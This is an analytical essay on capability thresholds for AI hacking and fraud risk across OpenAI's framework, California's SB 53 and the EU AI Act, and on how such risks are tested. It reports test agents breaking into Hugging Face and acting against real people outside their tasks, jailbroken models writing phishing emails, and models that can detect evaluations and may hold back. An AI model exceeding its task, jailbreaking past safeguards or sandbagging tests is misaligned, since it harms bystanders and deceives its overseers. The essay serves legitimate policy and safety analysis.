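In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The cyber levels mostly cover what outsiders could do with a released model and what staff could do with one in wide internal use, but this damage came from a test run.

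Then, on August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what it changed:

- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold.
- It required stricter isolation from the internet for Astra and for other hacking-related work, and left many projects paused until they met the new standard.
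- It began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is good evidence that a company's own levels can lead it to make expensive changes. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the Critical level, because OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason.

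The framework had promised that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI was still promising the update and continuing some Astra training that met the new security rules. OpenAI could argue that these rules were the missing standard, but in that case it wrote the standard after the model that needed it already existed.

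On September 1, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated the model, by then named GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical cyber level, and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full ability to a small group of testers. At the High level, OpenAI had used filters and verified access for a model that most customers could use. At the Critical level, it introduced controls on training and kept the strongest abilities from nearly everyone, but neither designation required new measures against scams.

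### Vague, hard to compare and easy to rewrite

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

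The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and some of the scoring was subjective. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. Low scores are unsurprising for a practice only a few years old, but the median company was still far below what the industry had already shown to be possible, since a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

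METR compares twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It counts three that contain no capability thresholds and four that set no conditions for halting development, figures that Anterola and colleagues cite.

Companies can also change their own thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework divided experts, according to Fortune. Some praised its clearer categories. Critics included Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had not included this in its list of changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi also warned that the list was incomplete and objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk.

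SB 53 now deals with part of this problem. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The justification doesn't have to be good, though, and a company could in principle loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule and explain the change three weeks later. Companies may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

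Competition adds pressure to loosen thresholds. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It has to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay "more protective" than the rival. The last condition still allows safeguards to weaken at one company after another. If one company blocks 50% of dangerous requests, a second could lower its own rate to 60%, and a third could then lower its rate to 61%. Google also considers what rival models can do and how well their makers protect them. Every company could then use its rivals as an excuse to weaken its safeguards, which is the danger that Koessler and colleagues saw in the choice of baseline.

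### Should companies set the levels?

The reply to these criticisms is that nobody else knows enough to set the levels. Developers see a model months before the public does and can test it without its safeguards. The expert group that Newsom convened, which the Assembly Committee quotes, agreed that the leading laboratories have the most complete information about their models' abilities and risks. But the group compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose firms knew about the dangers of smoking and hid them, and concluded that AI companies should have to disclose what they know. Knowing the most about a model doesn't by itself make a company the right judge of how much danger is acceptable to everyone else.

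A better argument for letting companies set their own levels is that they can update them faster than legislators can. California took 19 months to get from the first draft of SB 1047 to a signed SB 53, and a statute that named a particular hacking test in 2024 would be useless today. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, one of which added manipulation. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message, writing that regulation has to keep pace with the technology. However, companies also used this freedom to remove persuasion and an unfinished cyber category from their frameworks while models were getting better at both.

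Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that levels developers assign themselves are quick to set but lack independent checks, while levels in a statute have authority but are slow and crude. They would have an independent body assign levels by testing models against published criteria. Their proposal concerns who may use which models, but the reasoning applies to capability levels too.

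Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum level, measured the same way at every company. They think this is feasible for hacking, because OpenAI's High level and Google's cyber level describe roughly the same harm. It isn't yet feasible for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no equivalent at Google or Anthropic, or for biology, where they found too little evidence to support a number. A minimum would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by setting a weak threshold. But it could become the level that every company aims for, and it would need an authority with the power to audit and penalise companies.

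The FRONTIER Act as introduced would create some of that authority, because licensed outside bodies would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. It would not give those bodies a common capability level to apply, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. A minimum that a federal agency could revise each year would fix this without Congress having to write a hacking test into law. Nobody has proposed a similar minimum for fraud, and companies would first have to agree that fraud needs a capability level.

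## How scam and hacking capabilities are tested

A capability level is of little use unless someone can test whether a model has reached it. The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare what one group of people achieves with a model to what a similar group achieves without it. Such experiments are expensive, and for the most serious harms they mostly can't be run, so researchers often measure something easier, such as whether a model can fool a volunteer or take over a practice network by itself.

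### Scam emails

Email scams are easy to test on real people because a researcher can replace the dangerous link with a harmless one. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers through two seniors' groups in California. They sent the volunteers 268 phishing emails written by chatbots, and 12 people (11%) opened a link. With so few clicks, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be about 6% to 18%.

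The 11% doesn't measure uplift, because the volunteers received no emails written by people for comparison. It is also an uncertain guide to real harm, because the volunteers knew they had joined a study of emails and may have been more careful than usual, and because a click doesn't always lead to a theft. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

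*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial that divided 101 people among four kinds of email. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails a model produced alone, and 56% for emails a model produced with human help.

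Groups of about 25 people are too small to rank the last three groups, but the gap between click rates of 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance. An expert saves only hours of work, but a beginner who would otherwise have sent the generic email gets more than four times as many clicks.

Researchers have to stop well short of committing real fraud, and some stop even earlier. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had 70 people rate emails that were not aimed at them. The raters found a model's personalised emails less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers thought that sending the personalised emails to the people described in them would raise substantial ethical concerns. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, because people looking for signs of fraud read differently from people clearing their inbox.

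### Scam conversations

In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks befriending the victim before mentioning money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated this first stage. Volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people in the analysis, ten (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. Participants also scored the AI higher on trust questionnaires.

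The result is striking, but the sample is weak. Another ten people dropped out, and the volunteers came from one researcher's university and its networks. The human partners had only six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better. The humans also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may simply have wanted the productivity tool more. However, the agent ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more convincing.

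Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. The main barrier to this was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. A test can therefore show that a model is able to do a scammer's work years before criminals use it that way.

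### Persuading people to part with money

The best persuasion study to date is much larger and involves real money, though no fraud. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who held nearly 19,000 text conversations with either a human or a model.

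In the first three experiments, which concerned political opinions, the models changed people's minds more than members of the public, professional canvassers or elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still outperformed them by an average of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

The fourth experiment gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, in the control group, to a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

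Giving a real charity £1 that a researcher has just handed over is very different from emptying a savings account for a scammer. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the model or the fundraisers. This fading matters less for fraud than for politics, because a scammer needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the transfer goes through.

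In the opinion experiments, the model's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The model's advantage over the debaters might therefore shrink or disappear in a fake phone call, where it would have to speak at a human pace. Matching a skilled human would still make fraud much cheaper, since software can hold thousands of calls at once.

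More worrying for fraud, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

### Hacking a simulated network

Researchers test a model's hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with weaknesses that the model has to find and exploit. AISI arranges the weaknesses into a chain of steps, from gaining initial access to controlling the network. Its best-known range has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

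AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first full completion, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model did twice as well a month later. In the summer, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, published joint results with AISI for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covered the harder range in the table on December 1, and Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

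| Range | Results published | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 steps | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 32 steps | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| 32 steps | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| 32 steps | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Hardened | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Hardened | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
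| Hardened | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough score. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds 6 times in 10 could have a rate from 26% to 88%. The two results for Mythos Preview could therefore reflect no improvement, though the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other cyber range, which involves industrial equipment. The count for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, as Anterola and colleagues give it as 2 of 10, citing OpenAI's own document on the model.

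Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum level that applies once a model's completion rate on this range is "distinguishable from zero". They intend a confidence interval to prevent one lucky run from triggering it, but under their formula, the lower end of the interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One completion in ten attempts would be enough, so the minimum level would apply to Kimi K3.

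The hardened range has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. A typical run by the newer Astra model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Results of 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12 are much firmer evidence than 3 out of 10, since either would be very unlikely if the true success rate were below about 70%.

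The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' abilities, since they might do more with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance. It is less clear that the results show the minimum danger to real companies. The range had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one standard security feature for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended.

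The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also noted that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its attacks did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. These findings don't contradict AISI's, because the targets were different. But they show that conclusions about a model's hacking ability depend heavily on what counts as "hardened", a term OpenAI also uses to define both its High and Critical levels.

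Cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone, which fits SB 53's clause on unsupervised attacks quite well. They do not show how much a model adds to a human hacker's ability, and AISI did not measure this on the hardened range.

### Novices in a laboratory

The cleanest measurement of uplift comes from research on the most severe harms, where an experiment on the harm itself is unthinkable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

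Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The models appear to have made no difference, and chance alone would often produce a gap this large (p = 0.76).

But the trial doesn't rule out a large effect either. A rough calculation from four and five successes gives a plausible range for the completion rate with the models, from about a fifth of the rate without them to nearly triple. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 630 people, four times as many as the trial had. Such trials are slow and expensive, so the models in a larger one would probably be out of date by the time the results were published.

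The results for individual tasks are a little more informative, because more people completed them. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore a modest benefit, but there could be no benefit or a large one. The researchers ran the trial in the summer of 2025, several generations of models ago.

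Many people expected a clearer result from the trial because models score highly on written biology tests. Those tests measure whether a model can answer correctly, but the trial's result also depended on whether beginners asked the right questions, understood the replies and had the manual skill to act on them.

### From a test score to deaths and dollars

SB 53 asks about deaths, injuries and damage, so a developer has to make assumptions to get from a test score to any of them. For hacking, the chain can be written as

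billion-dollar incidents a year = N × a × t × d × s

where N is the number of serious attempts, a is the chance that an attacker gets the first foothold, t is the model's score on the range, d is the chance that the attack survives real defenders, and s is the chance that a successful attack does more than $1 billion of damage. The range measures only t, because it starts after the foothold and has nobody defending it. The table uses the same score with two invented sets of guesses.

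| | Low guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a foothold (a) | 10% | 10% |
| Score on the range (t) | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of surviving defenders (d) | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of damage above $1 billion (s) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected incidents a year | 0.006 | 0.3 |

The low guesses give one catastrophe in about 170 years, and the high guesses give one roughly every three years. Halving the score would only halve each rate, so the guesses about defenders (d) and damage (s) matter far more than the test does. Researchers could estimate d better by putting human defenders into the ranges, which AISI has said it wants to do. Better testing would not improve the estimate of s, which depends on the victim and on what the attacker wants.

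An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of tries as well as the model's score. If failures have no consequences, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. In a real network, the first failure might alert the security team and prevent a second try.

Concluding that a model is safe from a low score also requires assumptions. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming based its conclusion on the model's failed tests and on the claim that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that this claim is unproven, because the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents caused enormous losses without any stealth. The safety case's conclusion could therefore be wrong even if the test results are accurate.

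For biology, Anterola and colleagues tried to fill in a similar chain and declined to give a number. They divide an attack into six stages. Models help most with the stages that depend on information, which are also the ones that existing tests cover. Other stages depend on materials or hands-on skill, and for two of the most consequential ones researchers have no agreed test of what AI adds. If a model doubles the chance of success at one stage, it doubles the chance for the whole chain, but that chance may still be tiny. Nobody knows the chance of success without AI, because there have been so few attempts.

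Scams also depend on a chain of events, from a click to a payment to a loss, and a bank may interrupt it, as it did for the retired physician. But researchers can run a new trial in weeks, and a badly wrong forecast will show up in the complaint figures. Those figures are poor, but they provide a check, whereas a forecast of an engineered pandemic could be checked only if the pandemic happened.

### What weakens the tests

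Researchers who test scam assistance and those who test serious hacking capabilities usually test different things. AISI tested the Astra models with their hacking safeguards disabled, and AISI and CAISI did the same with the closed American models when comparing them with Kimi K3. The results describe what someone could get if they stole the model, were a fully trusted customer or had a perfect jailbreak. An ordinary user gets much less. This difference hardly matters for Kimi K3, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

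Scam researchers mostly leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. Heiding and Lermen sent 240 requests for scam messages to six models. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one way of asking. This is the more useful test for everyday fraud, because nobody doubts that the models can write the messages. Filters that check a conversation afterwards did even worse. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used filters on romance-scam conversations, and none of the filters detected any of the scams, probably because each message looks like ordinary kindness.

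A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test could hold back and seem less capable than it is, or attack more boldly than it would if it thought the target was real. A small network with no users gives a model plenty of clues that it is in a test. Scam studies have less of this problem because the model is talking to a real person.

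Tests also become too easy as models improve. Besides its ranges, AISI has a set of shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI can still plot a trend only because it limits models to processing 2.5 million tokens of text per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the calculation to work. A test that every leading model passes still shows that they have reached some level of skill, but not how far beyond it they are, which a company needs to know to separate a High model from a Critical one.

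The token limit affects the score. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the 32-step range, and performance was still rising at that limit. Anterola and colleagues therefore want any threshold to specify the token limit, since a model that fails every attempt at one limit might succeed at a higher one.

Finally, the tests can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Until then it had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI has since tightened that access, and it ran the hardened range with the internet off. Turning the internet off protects bystanders but makes the test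 less like a real attack.

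## How the EU AI Act grades risk without a damage figure

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money. It grades AI systems by their use and, separately, the general-purpose models underlying them by their capability. A scam that takes one pensioner's savings can break the strictest rule on uses, although it would hardly count in the grading of models.

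### Four categories of use

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) describe four categories of use. The guidelines, issued by the EU's executive body, interpret the Act but do not bind the courts. The table shows where fraud appears in each category.

| Category | What the Act requires | Where fraud comes in |
|---|---|---|
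| Unacceptable risk | Nobody may sell or use the system | Systems that cause significant harm by deceiving people or exploiting vulnerable ones |
| High risk | Checks, documentation and human oversight | Only in an exception, for tools that detect fraud |
| Transparency risk | People must learn that a chatbot or deepfake is artificial | Cloned voices and fake videos |
| Minimal risk | Nothing, though companies may adopt voluntary codes | Most everyday uses, such as drafting a letter |

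The Act's "high-risk" category, whose name can mislead readers of the American laws, covers uses such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, where a bad decision harms one person at a time. Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops and sells it) states in its instructions and advertising. Providers don't advertise systems for committing fraud, so fraud isn't on the list of high-risk uses. It appears only in an exception to the creditworthiness category, which exempts software that detects financial fraud. The duties for high-risk uses have not taken effect yet.

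### When a scam is a banned practice

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them can cover fraud. The ban on harmful manipulation has four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person then decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
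4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a chatbot phones the pensioner, poses as her bank and persuades her to move her savings. The call probably meets all four conditions, because the Commission counts financial loss as a harm alongside physical and psychological injury. One of its examples is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice and causes "scams and significant harms". The US FTC's impersonation rule doesn't cover calls that imitate a friend or relative.

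The other ban concerns systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include scams and deceptive investment schemes aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. Loneliness alone doesn't count as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely, so the manipulation ban fits most romance scams better.

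Neither ban requires anyone to have intended the deception, which avoids SB 53's difficulty over what an imagined human thief would have known. An agent that has learned to invent account balances because this keeps investors paying can violate the EU ban even if its owner did not know. However, the Commission would usually not count a chatbot's accidental falsehoods as deceptive techniques if the provider had warned users about them and built in safeguards.

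The law is less clear when a scammer reads a victim a script that a chatbot wrote. The ban applies to an AI system that "deploys" deceptive techniques, and here the scammer does the deceiving. The Commission also mentions deceptive AI-generated content, which could include the script, but its scam examples mostly involve systems that deal with the victim directly. Google's manipulation level has a similar gap.

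### How much harm is significant

The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The European Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The Commission also wants authorities to consider cumulative effects, but says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant".

That last condition almost reverses the logic of a damage threshold. A system that tricks one pensioner out of €10,000 could break the ban, while one that tricks a million people out of €3 each probably wouldn't, even though the total loss would be €3 million.

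The Commission also treats frequency differently from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who do not count a harm that happens regularly as severe. Under the Commission's guidelines, short-lived and reversible effects may fall below the threshold "unless they occur frequently". Both views make sense for their purposes, since Shah and colleagues are concerned with precaution and the Commission with which existing harms are bad enough to ban. As a result, the regularity of fraud is a reason for special treatment under the Commission's approach but a reason against it under Shah and colleagues'.

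Some deception remains legal because it does no serious harm. For example, a company may send its staff fake phishing messages written by AI to teach them to recognise real ones.

### Whether a developer answers for a criminal's misuse

The bans apply to providers and deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The Act exempts purely personal use, but according to the European Commission criminal activity can't count as purely personal. A scammer who uses an AI system is therefore a deployer, and the Act applies to him even if he is outside the EU, as long as he uses the system's output in the EU. He could face a fine of up to €35 million, but this adds little to the law on fraud, because a market regulator probably can't find a scammer the police can't find.

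The ban on placing harmful systems on the market matters more, because providers are easier to find. In the Commission's reading, a provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or to be directly used for a banned practice. The provider should build in effective, feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and should forbid banned uses in its terms. It doesn't have to monitor all its customers, but it should act if it learns that a particular customer is breaking those terms.

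A criminal's misuse therefore doesn't automatically make the provider liable. A company that tests its chatbot against scam requests and closes fraudulent accounts has a good defence if someone gets past its safeguards with an elaborate jailbreak. The defence is much weaker for a company that sells voice cloning without any checks after repeated reports of fraud. Like the FTC's 2024 proposal on impersonation tools, this duty doesn't reward companies for failing to look for misuse, because a provider must consider foreseeable misuse before it knows of any.

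This reading could still fail in court. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. It will also be hard to prove that a general chatbot, most of whose users are honest, was "reasonably likely" to serve scammers. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned practices, but a developer that publishes its model's files can do little about people who later remove the safeguards.

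The transparency duties add a weaker protection. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must disclose that a deepfake (realistic AI-made audio, images or video) is artificial. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice won't disclose it, so this duty mainly gives authorities another offence to charge him with. The Commission notes that failing to label a deepfake may also be a deceptive technique under the ban. The Act also requires providers to build machine-readable marks into AI-generated content, which could help more. A telephone company might detect a marked voice if the fraudster's tool adds the mark and the mark survives the call.

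### Models with systemic risk

The Act also grades general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Every provider of such a model has basic duties on documentation and copyright. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure their models against attack and theft.

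The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so which capabilities qualify changes as models improve.

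The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold as technology develops, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise it. The EU Act has no revenue test, so a research company with no sales would face the same main duties as a leading laboratory once it put its model on the market.

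The word "specific" serves much of the same purpose as an uplift test in the American laws. Small, old models can already write a convincing fake bank message, so that risk is not specific to the most capable models, however much money fraudsters steal with such messages. The risk from an agent that could run a hundred thousand personal conversations at once and adapt its lies to each victim might be.

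### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, written by independent experts whom the EU appointed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

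Signatories must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which includes making it much easier for an attacker to build or use such weapons.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

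They must also look for other systemic risks in the areas listed in the Act's definition, including fundamental rights, which none of the American frontier laws mention in their severity thresholds. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Commission statement that lists risks to fundamental rights alongside those from chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

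Fraud could fall under the Code's manipulation risk, since a scam that reaches hundreds of thousands of people distorts the behaviour of a large population. But the Code's description of that risk seems aimed at propaganda and political influence, and a company could reasonably conclude that ordinary scams don't fit. The description of cyber offence mentions scaling attacks, which gives some support to Lukosiute and colleagues' suggestion that the Code could cover many small attacks, though the argument works better for ransomware than for fake bank calls.

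### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Signatories don't receive a maximum level of risk from the EU. They write their own, in a process that runs as follows:

1. The company identifies its model's systemic risks and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For each of the four compulsory risks, at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current ability.
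4. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

Suppose a company's next cyber tier begins when a model can take over a simulated corporate network, and the model fails all ten attempts. Ten failures are still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 31%. The margin has to allow for this uncertainty, for better tools that may appear after the test, and for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. A careful company might therefore apply the next tier's protections when the model first completes most of the steps.

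The Code lets signatories express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers. One example of a numerical format combines a probability range with a range of damage in euros, but leaves both blank, so signatories choose the figures.

Companies still write their own capability thresholds, but they face more outside pressure than under SB 53. Signatories must make the tiers measurable, estimate when they will reach the next one, and give unredacted copies of their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also send the Office a report justifying each decision to release a model.

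As under SB 53, a company could set a threshold that its models won't reach for years. The Code doesn't specify how far away the next tier should be, so the safeguard depends on whether officials read the company's justification critically and know enough to challenge it.

### What changes without a number

Under the Code, a company would have to consider a cyberattack on a water system even if the deaths and the damage both fell just short of SB 53's figures. The Code also doesn't require that the harm come from a single incident or that the model act largely unsupervised, so it covers a model's attack on the power grid as clearly when a hacker directs it as when the model acts alone.

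Without a damage figure, a company can't work out from the text whether a particular risk is large enough to count as systemic. A model that slightly raises the chance of many medium-sized ransomware attacks may or may not pose a systemic risk, and two honest companies could disagree. Under Measure 4.1, the Code's rule on acceptance, each company is expected to justify its answer, which may lead to longer documents and more legal caution without bringing companies to agree.

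A damage figure gives American developers less certainty than it appears to, because they still have to predict the damage. The EU's approach focuses on the quality of a company's reasoning rather than the size of the harm. That is probably better for risks that nobody can quantify, such as loss of control, but worse for companies that want to know in advance whether they have complied.

SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish its plans and follow them, while a signatory to the Code must not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. A vague threshold is a bigger problem under the Code, because a mistake in applying it could delay a product, not just affect a report.

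### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Samwald and colleagues set different deadlines for reporting different kinds of serious incident. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved. The company must report if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
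| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's files or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

After the first report, a company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

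Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cyber breach, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. A likely reason is that a breach can spread while the company writes its report, and a warning on day five may protect the next victim.

These thresholds are far below SB 53's 50 people. One death counts, and so does serious harm to property, with no minimum amount. Read literally, that could include a pensioner losing her life savings to a scam that used a chatbot. In practice, her bank will rarely know which model wrote the script, and the model's developer will rarely learn of the loss. But if another criminal used Claude Code for a data theft like the one in 2025, Anthropic would probably have to report the case within five days of discovering it. Companies may combine several similar incidents in one report, so repeated scams need not be reported separately.

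### Enforcement, and models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can now also demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

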